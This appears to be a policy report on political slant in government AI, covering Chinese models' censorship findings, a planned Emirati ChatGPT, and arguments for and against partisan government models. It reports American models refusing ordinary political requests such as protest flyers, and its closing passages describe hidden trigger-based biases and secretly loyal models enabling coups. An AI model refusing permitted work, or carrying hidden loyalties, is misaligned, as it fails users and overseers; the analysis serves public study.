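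CAISI is an interested party. Its task includes assessing what the administration calls "adversary" AI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Its findings point in the same direction as the academic work, but the exact ratio depends on which statements its staff counted as misleading. CAISI's 2026 evaluations, of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May and GLM-5.2 in July (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026), don't update the figures. They cover capability and, for GLM, security, but didn't test for censorship or official narratives.

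The most detailed results by topic come from CEIAS, which asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi began with Australia and then praised China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. The models answered questions about cuisine, geography and education normally, except for Taiwan, where even a question about food could prompt a statement that the island belongs to China. The table shows how often Chinese official content replaced much or all of the answer on the ten most sensitive topics.

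| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

CEIAS asked each question only once in each language, through a service that may have added its own instructions, and Claude scored the answers. The gaps for the first three models are too large for these weaknesses to explain easily.

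Other tests disagree about whether the language of the question matters. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts, in which questions in English, French and Japanese got almost the same refusals and official lines as those in Mandarin. How testers accessed the models may partly explain the disagreement. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that DeepSeek's official app adds filters that interrupt or overwrite answers, and CEIAS did not use the companies' apps. The choice of measure also matters, because a test that counted only refusals would miss deflections, such as sending the user to official channels. Liu and colleagues found that models deflected in 23% of political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English.

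American models also have this problem. In the same experiment, they refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports a study in *Nature* that identified Chinese state media in training text as one cause. GPT-4o's answers about Chinese leaders and institutions were more favourable in Chinese than in English 84% of the time, and Claude Opus's were 88% of the time. Meta's Oversight Board also found that Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and produced every one about Donald Trump. Two other American models refused no political requests. No law required the models to behave this way, so a government can import some of another state's outlook without buying that state's models.

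### How far the tilt spreads

The Chinese rules have not stopped companies from building very capable models. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models and judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable openly downloadable model in the world at its release. Political training might still have made these models less capable, but nobody outside the companies has a copy without that training to compare.

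Refusals mostly concern Chinese politics. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models on general Wikipedia topics and found that DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, fewer than GPT-4.1's 3.9%. DeepSeek's refusals concentrated on subjects such as free speech in China. There are odd exceptions, such as DeepSeek's refusal to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

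Political analysis suffers much more, even on topics unrelated to China. An official who asked Kimi or DeepSeek about the treatment of minorities in Estonia or Mongolia could get a statement of Beijing's position instead. About two-thirds of the biased English answers that CEIAS flagged were complete diversions, which a reader would notice at once. Partial diversions are more dangerous in a briefing because they look like answers.

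The evidence on legal analysis is less clear. Two Chinese models, versions of Qwen and MiniMax, had the highest unevenness scores in Abboud and colleagues' test with swapped countries, but a small OpenAI model came close behind. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* found that DeepSeek-V3 leaned towards escalation in its foreign policy advice. Nothing links that leaning to the party line, and Chinese models were at both extremes in the later nuclear benchmark.

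Advice on other subjects can go wrong when politics is part of the problem. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that DeepSeek, when asked about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province, supported suppressing the affected parents' protests and restricting press coverage to avoid "unnecessary social panic". A health ministry would want to know why the parents were protesting. This single example doesn't show how often the model gives such advice.

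The claim that political terms in a prompt make a model's code less secure rests mainly on one company's work. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or the banned religious movement Falun Gong, even though they were irrelevant to the task. The share of programs with vulnerabilities rose from 19% without such terms to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, according to The Hacker News (2025).

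CrowdStrike sells security products, and Lawfare suspected it of picking an especially bad case. The study's design makes that suspicion reasonable. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of trigger words on 50 tasks, five times each, or 250 programs per combination. Even if the words had no effect, the worst of the 121 combinations would probably produce vulnerable code about 25% of the time by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for why several of the significant triggers were subjects the Chinese government censors. The effect is also small compared with the differences between models. Technology Decisions' *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* reports that one Western model wrote vulnerable code 51% of the time with no trigger words. The finding justifies testing newer models for the same fault,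 but it doesn't establish that political training makes a model write worse code.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* describes retrained versions of DeepSeek-R1 that refuse fewer political questions and keep their ability to reason, which suggests that a model's general ability does not depend closely on its political line. But Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency found, in *Guided Intelligence*, that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance. Both findings can be true, because it is easier to train a model to stop refusing than to find every place where it leaves out a fact or borrows an official phrase.

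### A ChatGPT for the Emirati government

*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, Semafor, 6 February 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, on a fine-tuned ChatGPT for the UAE. G42's chairman is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. The model would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. A single anonymous source who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This doesn't show that OpenAI agreed, and the details were still under discussion.

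OpenAI officials told Semafor that the special version was for the government's own use. The public in the UAE would keep the global ChatGPT, which OpenAI planned to adapt where Emirati law prohibits certain content, telling users when a restriction applied. Users who see such a notice can look elsewhere, but people reading a briefing worded to follow a political line would get no warning. Building in a political line would also be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated position that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction.

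Text that takes the monarchy's side would be an ideological tilt only where the task calls for analysis. Such a tilt would be harder to detect than in Britain, because the UAE has no parties and China allows none to compete for power. A tester can't compare a model's work before and after a change of governing party, so they would have to compare its analysis with the evidence.

### Stability, sovereignty and cultural fit

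The Chinese government justifies its rules mainly by national security and social stability. Some of the rules, such as those on terrorism, ethnic hatred and violations of privacy, would be uncontroversial in most countries. But the models refuse much more than preventing unrest would require. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refused 42% of requests that only expressed opposition to a government, without trying to organise anyone. They argue that this harms the rulers themselves, who have traditionally tolerated some criticism because they learn from it about local corruption and failed policies.

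In the UAE, the case for such a model rests on sovereignty and culture. Only the United States and China have the most advanced models, so every other government depends on models whose values foreigners chose. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compares how 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and reports systematic differences between models from Arabic countries, China, Russia and the West. It is reasonable to want a model that understands Emirati Arabic and local customs, but a model can understand both without taking the monarchy's side on a contested question.

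*China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, by Human Rights in China, objects that the Chinese rules suppress dissent and also affect users abroad, who never lived under them. Pan and Xu write that the people who know least about a subject suffer most, because they can't tell that an answer is incomplete. Officials who ask for a briefing on an unfamiliar subject are often in that position. China's standard covers only services offered to the public, so a ministry in Beijing could give its own analysts a model without the restrictions. If it adapted an ordinary commercial model instead, its analysts could get answers with the omissions meant for the public.

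## Arguments for giving government AI a political outlook

An elected government has a stronger claim to give AI its own political outlook than China's government, whose rules build in an outlook that nobody chose in a contested election. Few people make this case openly, and most of it is reconstructed from older debates about officials, engineers and intelligence analysts.

### The democratic mandate

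1. Voters choose an administration partly for its programme.
2. The instruments of the executive branch should carry out that programme, within the law.
3. An instrument carries out a programme most faithfully when it shares the outlook behind it.
4. AI models are now instruments of the executive branch.
5. Therefore the government's AI should share the elected administration's outlook.

The political scientist Terry Moe supplied much of the theory behind these arguments in 1985. He argued that presidents of both parties try to control the whole government because voters hold them responsible for its performance. They move decisions into the White House and place loyal appointees in the agencies. They want "responsive competence", meaning skill that serves the president's aims, more than the "neutral competence" of staff who serve every president alike. According to *Revisiting the Administrative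 Presidency* (Lewis, 2009), Moe doubted that career staff would respond well to a president's direction. A language model seems to solve that problem cheaply. The United States has about 3,500 political appointees to direct millions of employees, but it could put a model on every desk.

Unitary executive theory adds a constitutional argument. It holds that the US Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to control everyone who exercises it. Supporters of the theory won a major victory in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), when the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, a regulator, at will. The majority reasoned that only officials whom the president can remove stay accountable to the president, "and the President to the people".

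Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, applies unitary executive theory to AI. A president can't personally supervise millions of decisions, but a model trained on the president's views could act as a "cognitive proxy" and bring those views into each one. Rozenshtein calls such a model "TrumpGPT" and describes it as a danger. *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026) gives the example of a Treasury employee asking such a model whether an email complies with presidential guidance.

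The ruling in *Slaughter* concerns the power to dismiss people, so it does not establish that a government AI model must share the president's outlook. A model has no job protection to remove, and an agency can replace it or rewrite its instructions at any time, subject to the contract. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists the position of ordinary civil servants among the questions the ruling may affect but did not settle. The justices also based the president's power partly on the duty to execute the laws faithfully, and the president's opponents passed many of those laws.

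The argument therefore depends on premise 3, that faithful work requires shared beliefs. The best reason to accept it is that officials have discretion. Statutes are often vague or in conflict, and an official who thinks a policy foolish can usually find a reason to delay it. Scott Kupor, the head of the US government's personnel agency, calls this "policy resistance" and, in *Initial Implementing Guidance for Schedule Policy/Career Final Rule* (2026), counts it among the civil service's longstanding problems.

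Yet the Trump administration's remedy does not require shared beliefs. A White House order of January 2025 provided for a category of policy staff whom agencies can dismiss more easily. These employees need not "personally or politically support" the president, but they must "faithfully implement" the administration's policies. Kupor's guidance forbids loyalty tests. Even some political appointees face a similar rule. According to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), the Secretary of Veterans Affairs may not consider the party of candidates for certain posts, but must consider whether they would be "suitable exponents of the President's policies", which they could be without believing in those policies, just as a lawyer can argue a client's case without believing it.

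A defender of the mandate argument could reply that these rules protect employees' freedom of conscience, whereas a model has no career or private life to intrude on, so the government could ask it for more than obedience. That is a fair reply, but it shows only that a shared outlook would be permissible, not that it would improve the model's work.

Lewis gives reasons to expect the opposite. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had two to three times as many appointees as other agencies of its size. He argues that the extra appointees made it less competent and eventually harder for the president to control, as its response to Hurricane Katrina showed. About 20 senior career managers left the CIA after Porter Goss arrived in 2004 with political aides from Congress. Most of this damage came from inexperience, rapid turnover and blocked careers, which a politically tuned model would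 not necessarily cause.

Lewis describes another problem that does apply to models, which is that politicians tend to mistake agreement for competence. Lyn Nofziger, an aide to Ronald Reagan, said he considered anyone who supported Reagan competent. An administration that judged its model the same way would miss any errors that flattered it. A model that shares the government's assumption that a tariff will raise wages is also less likely to alert a minister when wages are falling.

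An agency can also get responsive competence more simply, by giving a model a document that sets out the administration's programme and priorities and telling it to draft accordingly. The agency can then use mirrored prompts to check whether the drafts are as good for this government as for its rivals. If they are, sharing the government's outlook would not improve the model's work.

The mandate argument has an advocate in defence, although he does not ask for a shared outlook. Writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that the terms of war belong to "those most accountable to the American people" and not to companies. His claim is about who decides how the military uses a model, and a government could fully control that use even if the model had no political lean.

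### The inevitability of values

1. Training always builds values into a model, and some of them bear on politics.
2. A government therefore can't buy a model with no outlook. It can choose the outlook or leave the choice to a supplier.
3. An outlook that the government has chosen and declared does less harm than one that nobody has noticed.
4. Therefore the government should choose an outlook for its AI and declare it.

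Hagendorff argues that neutrality is impossible, and that it would be undesirable even if it were possible because it would mean indifference to harm. He does not discuss which AI systems governments should buy, so the rest of the argument is this report's reconstruction.

He does, however, offer a reason to choose a left-wing outlook. He cites research that associates left-led governments with lower inequality, better public health, lower military spending and more involvement in peace processes, and he concludes that an ethic of avoiding harm tends to favour such governments. These are correlations, and other differences between the governments may explain some of them. The conclusion is especially awkward for a defence ministry, which wants its model to analyse questions such as whether lower military spending prevents harm. The answer depends on how rivals respond, and a model trained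 to assume one answer would be useless for that analysis.

The government doesn't have to pick an outlook just because no model is free of values. Models differ a good deal in how one-sided their answers are, so a buyer can choose a small lean over a large one. Similarly, a football league can't find referees with no preferences, but it doesn't hire declared fans. A defender of picking an outlook might answer that even a small lean, repeated across a million files, changes thousands of decisions. That supports measuring and reducing the lean rather than deliberately adopting a larger one.

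Premise 3 is more persuasive, because people can at least argue about a lean they know of. But a warning may not protect the official who reads the model's advice, since noticing the bias did not clearly help the people in Fisher and colleagues' experiment. Disclosure probably helps legislators, journalists and the opposition more, because they can test the model and object to the results. A label such as "centre-left" is too vague for this, but they could check a published table of how the model treats each side on housing, policing and migration.

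An agency can also publish a table like that for a political lean it never chose. Nearly all the benefit in this argument comes from declaring an outlook, not from choosing one.

### A counterweight to an existing lean

1. Most leading models lean left by default.
2. That lean tilts the work that officials do with them.
3. A model that leans right would offset it.
4. Therefore governments should use right-leaning models until they restore the balance.

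If models leaned right, the same reasoning would support building left-leaning ones. Two companies have acted on something like it. Hagendorff quotes Meta as saying that leading models "historically have leaned left" and that it wants to remove bias from its Llama models. He also describes xAI's aim of making Grok an "anti-woke" alternative. Meta's stated aim is one model that can explain both sides of an issue, whereas adding an alternative that leans the other way results in two slanted models.

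Two slanted models balance each other only under narrow conditions. Suppose a welfare department uses a left-leaning model and a border agency uses one that leans equally far to the right. The slants cancel out on average across the government, but welfare claimants and migrants both get slanted decisions. Putting both models in each office would help only if every official read both answers and gave them equal weight.

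The natural reply is to correct each model separately, issue by issue, until mirrored prompts show no difference. This is a better plan, but it aims for a model without a tilt, so it no longer supports giving a model an outlook. It is also hard to carry out, as xAI's attempts to correct Grok showed. Whoever corrects the model must also know which answers are tilted, because premise 2 is false wherever the evidence supports the answer one side prefers.

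A more ambitious version would use AI to offset the politics of an agency's staff. Presidents already try to do this with political appointees. Lewis had experts rate American agencies as liberal, moderate or conservative. Between 2000, under Bill Clinton, and 2004, under George W. Bush, the share of managers who were political appointees rose by 6 percentage points in liberal agencies, 1 in moderate ones and 2 in conservative ones. This fits the idea that Bush used appointees to offset liberal staff, although Lewis warns that with so few agencies the differences could be due to chance.

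An agency that wanted a model to offset its staff's political leanings would have to find out how far they lean on each issue. Asking them would be uncomfortably close to the loyalty tests that Kupor's guidance rules out. Staff might also start to ignore a model they knew was meant to oppose them. If the concern is that officials overlook conservative objections, the agency could instead require every briefing to include the best objections from each side.

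### Loyalty to a country and its constitution

1. A defence ministry exists to protect a particular country and its constitutional order.
2. A tool for that work should favour the country and order it protects, because an indifferent tool might help an attacker just as readily.
3. Favouring a country and its constitution is a political outlook.
4. Therefore a defence ministry's AI should have a political outlook.

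The best-known case for this kind of loyalty is *The Technological Republic* (2025) by Alexander Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, and Nicholas Zamiska, another Palantir executive. According to Penguin's summary, America's best engineers once worked with the government and secured the West's dominant position, but that relationship has since eroded, with serious consequences. A sympathetic review in Quillette (2025) opens with the example of Google abruptly stopping work on a US government project in 2018.

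Karp and Zamiska want technology companies to help define and build a "national project". According to The Scholar's Stage's *Book Notes*, they believe that the nation should demand loyalty from those who prosper most in it, and that engineers waste their talent on conveniences for the well-off. Their argument is about what people and companies owe their country, and applying it to how a model is trained is this report's extension. Both work at Palantir, which sells software to the military, so they also have a commercial interest in the argument.

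The book's critics raise a problem for premise 3. A hostile review in The Bulwark says that Karp and Zamiska urge the left to give up its scepticism about the American project while the right is wrecking the machinery the project depends on. It also contrasts the book's concern for America's allies with Donald Trump and J. D. Vance's contempt for them. The problem remains even if one rejects this view of the parties, because American politicians disagree about whether loyalty to the United States includes loyalty to its European allies. Someone would have to settle that dispute for a model trained to serve "the national project". The Scholar's Stage accepts much of the book's description of Silicon Valley but complains that the book's critique "sticks to the shallows".

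A narrower commitment avoids most of these problems. A model could protect its country's secrets, refuse to help a foreign attacker, treat statutes and court rulings as binding, and serve whichever government lawfully holds office. It would need no view on taxes or on whether the current president's foreign policy is wise. One test is whether the model would need retraining after a change of government, as it would if it were loyal to an administration's programme rather than to the constitution.

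The commitment should also govern the model's aims, not its account of the facts. A general who wants to win needs an accurate count of the enemy's tanks and an honest report on his own side's weaknesses. A model that played down those weaknesses out of patriotism would help the enemy.

Even a thin commitment runs into disputes about what the Constitution means. The 2025 order on policy staff refers both to their constitutional oath and to "the vesting of executive authority solely in the President". The justices in *Slaughter* disagreed about how much that vesting implies. The dissenters pointed out that the Constitution has no clause on the president's power to dismiss officials and that views on it varied in the founding era. On the same day, in another case, the Court upheld job protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the institution's distinct history. A model trained on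 a simple version of either side's theory would have got one of the two cases wrong.

The model should follow the courts' current rulings and, where they haven't ruled, tell the official that the question is open, as a competent government lawyer would. A president may want more than this, but has a selfish reason to accept it. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, expect AI to reach the federal workforce "in this administration or a future one". Any president who builds models to follow the president's own reading of the constitution will leave them to a successor, possibly from the other party.

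### Rival advisers

1. Every adviser relies on assumptions, and those of a single adviser are hard to see.
2. Advisers with openly opposed outlooks expose each other's assumptions.
3. A decision-maker who hears them argue understands the evidence better than one who reads a single cautious summary.
4. Therefore a government should use several openly slanted assistants.

DiNapoli comes closest to proposing this for AI. He imagines a president consulting separate AI agents, one of which might do "red teaming", attacking a plan to find its faults. He also warns that flattery by AI could create a dangerous echo chamber at the top of government. But his agents differ in their jobs rather than their politics, so the political version of the argument goes beyond what he proposes.

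The United States tried something similar with people in 1976. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, believed that official estimates had understated the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. It proposed that outside experts examine the same secret data and see whether they reached different conclusions. William Colby, then director of the CIA, put off the idea, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it. The government's own analysts became known as Team A and the outside experts as Team B. The main account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978).

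Team B consisted of three panels. Two dealt with technical questions, and on those the committee found give-and-take and a clearly constructive contribution. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, dealt with Soviet objectives and concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and building forces to fight and win a nuclear war. The committee found little give-and-take on these broader issues. Everyone on Pipes's panel came from one segment of opinion, so its composition had "predetermined" the outcome.

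The contest was also uneven. The intelligence agencies sent fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate opponents. The exercise cast the agencies as doves, although their analysts held a broad range of views. The objectives panel spent much of its effort criticising old estimates, though its task was to produce alternatives to the current one. Then someone leaked one-sided accounts to the press.

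Three senators added separate views. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker, and said it had stifled more balanced opinions. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a panel meant to find out why past estimates had gone wrong should naturally be made up of people who disagreed with them. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged the quality of the two sides' work while refusing to ask which side was right.

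Wallop had a point, although according to Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, an unsympathetic account, Soviet military production began to stagnate in the mid-1970s and Team B dismissed the signs. The panel's complaint about hidden assumptions was a good one. The CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a history of the agency's work on the Soviet Union, acknowledges that analysts constantly judged Soviet intentions and more often assumed those judgments than stated them. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) holds that some of the faults Team B identified still affect American assessments. The episode suggests that a slanted adviser can be good at finding someone else's unstated assumptions and still replace them with worse ones.

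This partly supports premise 2. It gives less support to premise 3, because the readers did not get a fair contest. AI could fix some of these problems. An agency could give each assistant the same documents, questions and word limit, and it could run five assistants as easily as two, so nobody would have to treat a dispute as having only two sides. The choice of advisers would be harder to fix. Members of the board that wanted a bleaker estimate helped to select Team B, and a minister could likewise choose rival assistants that are likely to give the answer the minister wants.

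The advisers also don't need permanent outlooks. An official can ask one model for the best hawkish case and the best dovish case, then ask it where the two differ on the facts. Each text is openly one-sided because the official requested it, and the model goes back to ordinary work afterwards. A believer might search harder for evidence than someone playing a part, which would favour assistants with a built-in slant. We don't know whether this is true of language models, but researchers could test it by planting errors in a file and comparing how many errors officials catch with each kind of help.

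### What the arguments justify

Only the mandate argument would justify giving the whole government one partisan outlook, and it depends on the unproven claim that a model must share the beliefs behind a policy to carry it out well. Without that claim, the argument supports a model that follows lawful instructions equally well for every administration. The argument would be stronger with evidence that models do worse work for governments they disagree with. Even then, training a model to work equally well for both sides would probably be better than changing its politics after every election.

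The case for rival advisers supports partisan outlooks, but only if the same reader sees several of them, each clearly labelled. A ministry that kept only the adviser it liked would lose the benefit. The counterweight argument supports reducing a political lean, and the inevitability argument supports measuring and disclosing it. The loyalty argument justifies a lasting commitment to a country and its constitution. A defence ministry can reasonably require that commitment, and every party that accepts the constitution can share it.

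## Arguments against giving government AI a political outlook

Critics object to models that favour a party, a leader or a political programme. Their concerns range from bad advice to dictatorship. Few people object to a defence model that protects its country's secrets and follows its constitution.

### Accuracy

1. Leaders decide better when they learn the facts that count against their plans.
2. A model that shares a leader's outlook tends to leave out or play down such facts.
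3. The leader usually can't tell what is missing.
4. Therefore a government should not give its models its own outlook.

The analysts who wrote the Iraq estimates leaned towards what leaders already believed without being ordered to. Premise 3 has some experimental support. In Fisher and colleagues' budget experiment, the slanted chatbots differed from the neutral one in the considerations they raised, so there were no false statements for users to notice.

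A defender of loyal models could answer that leaders ignore bad news from people they regard as opponents. The political scientist Randall Calvert argued in 1985 that a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one, because a warning to drop a plan carries unusual weight when it comes from someone who normally likes the leader's plans.

Suppose 40 of a government's 100 plans would fail. A loyal model warns against 16 of those 40 and, wrongly, against 3 of the 60 that would succeed. An even-handed model warns against 32 of the bad plans and 12 of the good ones. The loyal model's warnings are right 84% of the time (16 of 19) and the even-handed model's 73% (32 of 44). A leader so attached to the plans that they would drop one only if it were at least 80% likely to fail should act on the loyal model's warnings and ignore the even-handed model's. But a leader who needs only 70% certainty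 would stop twice as many bad plans with the even-handed model, though also nine more good ones.

A stubborn leader does not need a model that shares their politics. An even-handed model can attach a probability to each warning, and the leader can then act only on the most probable ones. A leader may still dismiss anything from a model that seems to favour the other side, but a published record of the model's past forecasts would address that distrust better than a political slant would.

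The accuracy argument does not favour artificial balance. Hagendorff points out that a model which gave equal weight to fringe claims might look more neutral but would be less honest. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that models may also smoothly reconcile views on which people still disagree. Ministers miss unwelcome facts when they read a bland compromise, just as they do when they read a flattering memo.

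### Equal treatment

1. A state has power over citizens who reasonably disagree about how to live.
2. It must use that power in ways that it can justify to all of them.
3. It can't justify giving some citizens worse service because of their political views.
4. A model with the government's outlook is likely to give them worse service.
5. Therefore models that serve or judge citizens should not have that outlook.

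Premises 1 and 2 come from liberal philosophy. John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that state power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, could reasonably be expected to endorse. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) quotes one of his definitions of neutrality, under which a neutral state does nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine". A comprehensive doctrine is a person's whole view of life and morality, such as a religion.

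Larmore's *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism* (1999) bases this requirement on respect for persons. People can think and act on reasons. A state that makes them obey by threats alone treats them merely as means to public order, so states owe people rules that can be justified to them as well as to everyone else.

However, the principle may not apply to government software. Larmore agrees with Rawls that it mainly governs the choice of basic constitutional principles, which then allow majorities to settle many ordinary questions, sometimes by appealing to controversial ideals. The philosopher Gerald Gaus takes a stricter view, which *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* criticises. He holds that every use of political power, not only the power to settle a constitution, is coercive and needs a justification.

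Perfectionists reject neutrality itself, holding that a state may promote good ways of living even when citizens disagree about which ones are good. Joseph Raz, their best-known recent defender, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that much of what people value in their culture might not survive under strict neutrality. He believed that many incompatible ways of life deserve full respect, but that some are worthless and the state may discourage them. If Raz is right, a government could ask why its models may not promote good values too.

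Perfectionism still gives little support to a partisan model. Suppose a government subsidises opera because it thinks opera is valuable. Followers of Rawls will disagree with followers of Raz about the subsidy, but both can object if the tax office answers letters from opera lovers first. Premise 3 is about how a state applies its laws to individuals. A legislature can openly promote a value in a statute without officials treating anyone unequally under it.

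The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a perfectionist account of respect, in which a state respects citizens who disagree with it by telling them its reasons for favouring one ideal, so that they can examine them. A tilt in a model's scores gives citizens no reasons to examine. Steven Wall, another perfectionist, has formulated a limited principle of neutrality under which the state should not take sides between ideals that reason cannot rank. Many disputes between mainstream parties, such as how to trade economic growth against leisure, plausibly fall under this principle.

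The argument is strongest for systems that answer the public's questions or decide cases. It hardly applies to a model that drafts a minister's speech, since that provides no service to citizens, or to one that analyses a foreign army.

### Change of government

1. A rule that lets one government give its models an outlook lets the next government do the same.
2. A rule about public power is fair only if its supporters would accept it with their opponents in office.
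3. Most of them would not accept this one.
4. Therefore governments should not adopt it.

A thought experiment called the swap test illustrates premise 3. Suppose the North Party trains a model to share its outlook. The tax agency uses the model to choose whom to audit, the police use it to rank tips, and the defence ministry uses it to assess threats. The South Party then wins an election and takes over the system intact, including its access to records and the tools for setting its outlook.

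Suppose the North Party gives government AI its own political outlook, and the South Party then wins an election. If the South Party leaves that outlook in place, its ministers will get advice slanted against the programme they were elected on. North supporters might welcome this, but the same rule could one day let a South model obstruct a North government. If the South Party installs its own outlook instead, a model that reflects its view of who looks suspicious will choose which North supporters to audit. North supporters who accepted the original system but reject this one need to name a relevant difference between the parties. They can't just cite their belief that their side is right, since South supporters believe the same of theirs. The test resembles Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own position in society, except that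 here they don't know who will hold office.

Some people could honestly pass the swap test by arguing that election winners should get their own model, just as they appoint their own senior officials, and that losers should wait their turn. This position is consistent, but it relies on the losers getting a turn. A model that helps decide which voters to remove from the register, or which opposition donors to investigate, could make the next change of government less likely. Someone who accepts the arrangement because power changes hands therefore has a reason to exclude those uses.

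Retraining the model after each election would solve part of the problem, because the new government would no longer inherit a model that favours its opponents. In the United States, an incoming president has about eleven weeks between election and inauguration, which could be long enough to adapt and test a model. A new British prime minister usually takes office the day after the election and would start with the old model. Retraining may not remove an outlook completely, as developers who built on Chinese models found. An outgoing government could also deliberately leave in a bias that appears only when a request contains a certain marker.

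Even perfectly retraining the model to match each new government's outlook would not help citizens. A family that applied for a permit the week after an election could get a different answer from one that applied the week before, although parliament had not changed the law. In a coalition, three or four governing parties would also have to negotiate the model's outlook along with the budget.

### Professional independence

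1. Much government work takes expert judgement that ministers can't check for themselves.
2. They can rely on that judgement only if the expert's standards stay the same whichever party is in power.
3. A model with a partisan outlook follows the party's preferences where these conflict with professional standards.
4. Therefore government models should follow professional standards.

In *Emerging Conflicts in the Doctrines of Public Administration* (1956), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman used "neutral competence" to mean the ability to do the government's work expertly and by explicit, objective standards, regardless of party or personal loyalties. This competence makes role neutrality valuable, since an official who served every government equally badly would also be neutral.

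Kaufman also saw the main difficulty, which is that neutral experts and elected leaders can want different things. According to *Gaus Lecturer Kaufman Predicts Struggle Within Public Administration*, a report on one of his later lectures, officials' opposition to President Eisenhower's programmes had made this clear by 1956. Richard Nixon's hostility to the permanent bureaucracy and Ronald Reagan's use of appointments to overcome agency resistance confirmed it. Supporters of responsive competence conclude that leaders need staff who share their aims.

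Experts may also be less neutral than they suppose. *Expert Leadership and Democratic Administration* (1950) objected that "an administrator is not neutral merely because he wears no party label". Likewise, a model with no declared politics is not neutral if it leans one way by default.

Both difficulties are easier to deal with in a model than in a person. A model has no job to protect and no interest in its agency's budget, which removes two common motives for resisting a minister. An agency can also publish the standards it expects and use mirrored prompts to check whether the model meets them for both sides, whereas it cannot examine an official's private convictions in the same way. The standards can themselves be slanted, but the opposition can criticise them if they are published.

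The military version of the argument comes from Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957), which describes two ways for civilians to control an army. Under subjective control, a party, class or institution secures the officers' obedience by making them more like itself. Because civilians are divided, this gives one group power over the others, and its rivals compete for the officers' loyalty. Under objective control, civilians leave professional military matters to the officers, who in return stay out of politics and serve whoever holds legitimate authority.

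Under subjective control, a civilian group controls the armed forces by bringing them into line with its own politics. Training a defence model on the ruling party's outlook would do the same with software. Rival parties would have a strong reason to fight over the training, and officers who stayed out of politics would still receive partisan advice.

Huntington's critics reply that no clear line separates military decisions from political ones. Eliot Cohen argued in *Supreme Command* (2002) that successful wartime leaders, including Abraham Lincoln and Winston Churchill, constantly questioned their commanders and sometimes overruled them on military details. This is a good objection to leaving military decisions to officers, but it doesn't support giving advisers the leader's beliefs, because close questioning is useful only if the person answering might disagree.

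The analogy between models and military officers has limits. Huntington thought officers were professional because of their long education, sense of responsibility and membership of a distinct group. A model has none of these, so calling it professional can only mean that it passes tests of professional work. Civilians should also be able to intervene in anything a model does. Huntington's argument therefore supports political neutrality in military models but not independence from supervision.

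### Concentrated power

1. Anyone who tries to seize or keep power illegally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate.
2. Some of them may refuse, which makes such attempts harder.
3. Models loyal to a leader or party could do the same work without refusing.
4. Therefore governments should not use such models where they have power over people.

In August 1991, hardliners tried to take control of the Soviet Union. Members of the elite units they were counting on refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Human refusal is an unreliable protection, since plotters in many other coups have found enough willing soldiers, but they can't be sure that soldiers will obey.

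*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three ways AI could remove this protection. Heads of government or of companies could make AI systems loyal to themselves. Someone could build secret, hard-to-detect loyalties into AI models, and these might spread to the armed forces when they buy the models. A small group could gain sole access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. No one has yet carried out a coup in any of these ways, so the case rests on reasoning about what capable systems would make possible.

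A model can have a partisan outlook without being loyal to a person. It could favour low taxes and still decline to help falsify an election. But training a model to take the government's side in every dispute may also teach it to take that side against the courts, and routine work would not reveal whether it had learned this.

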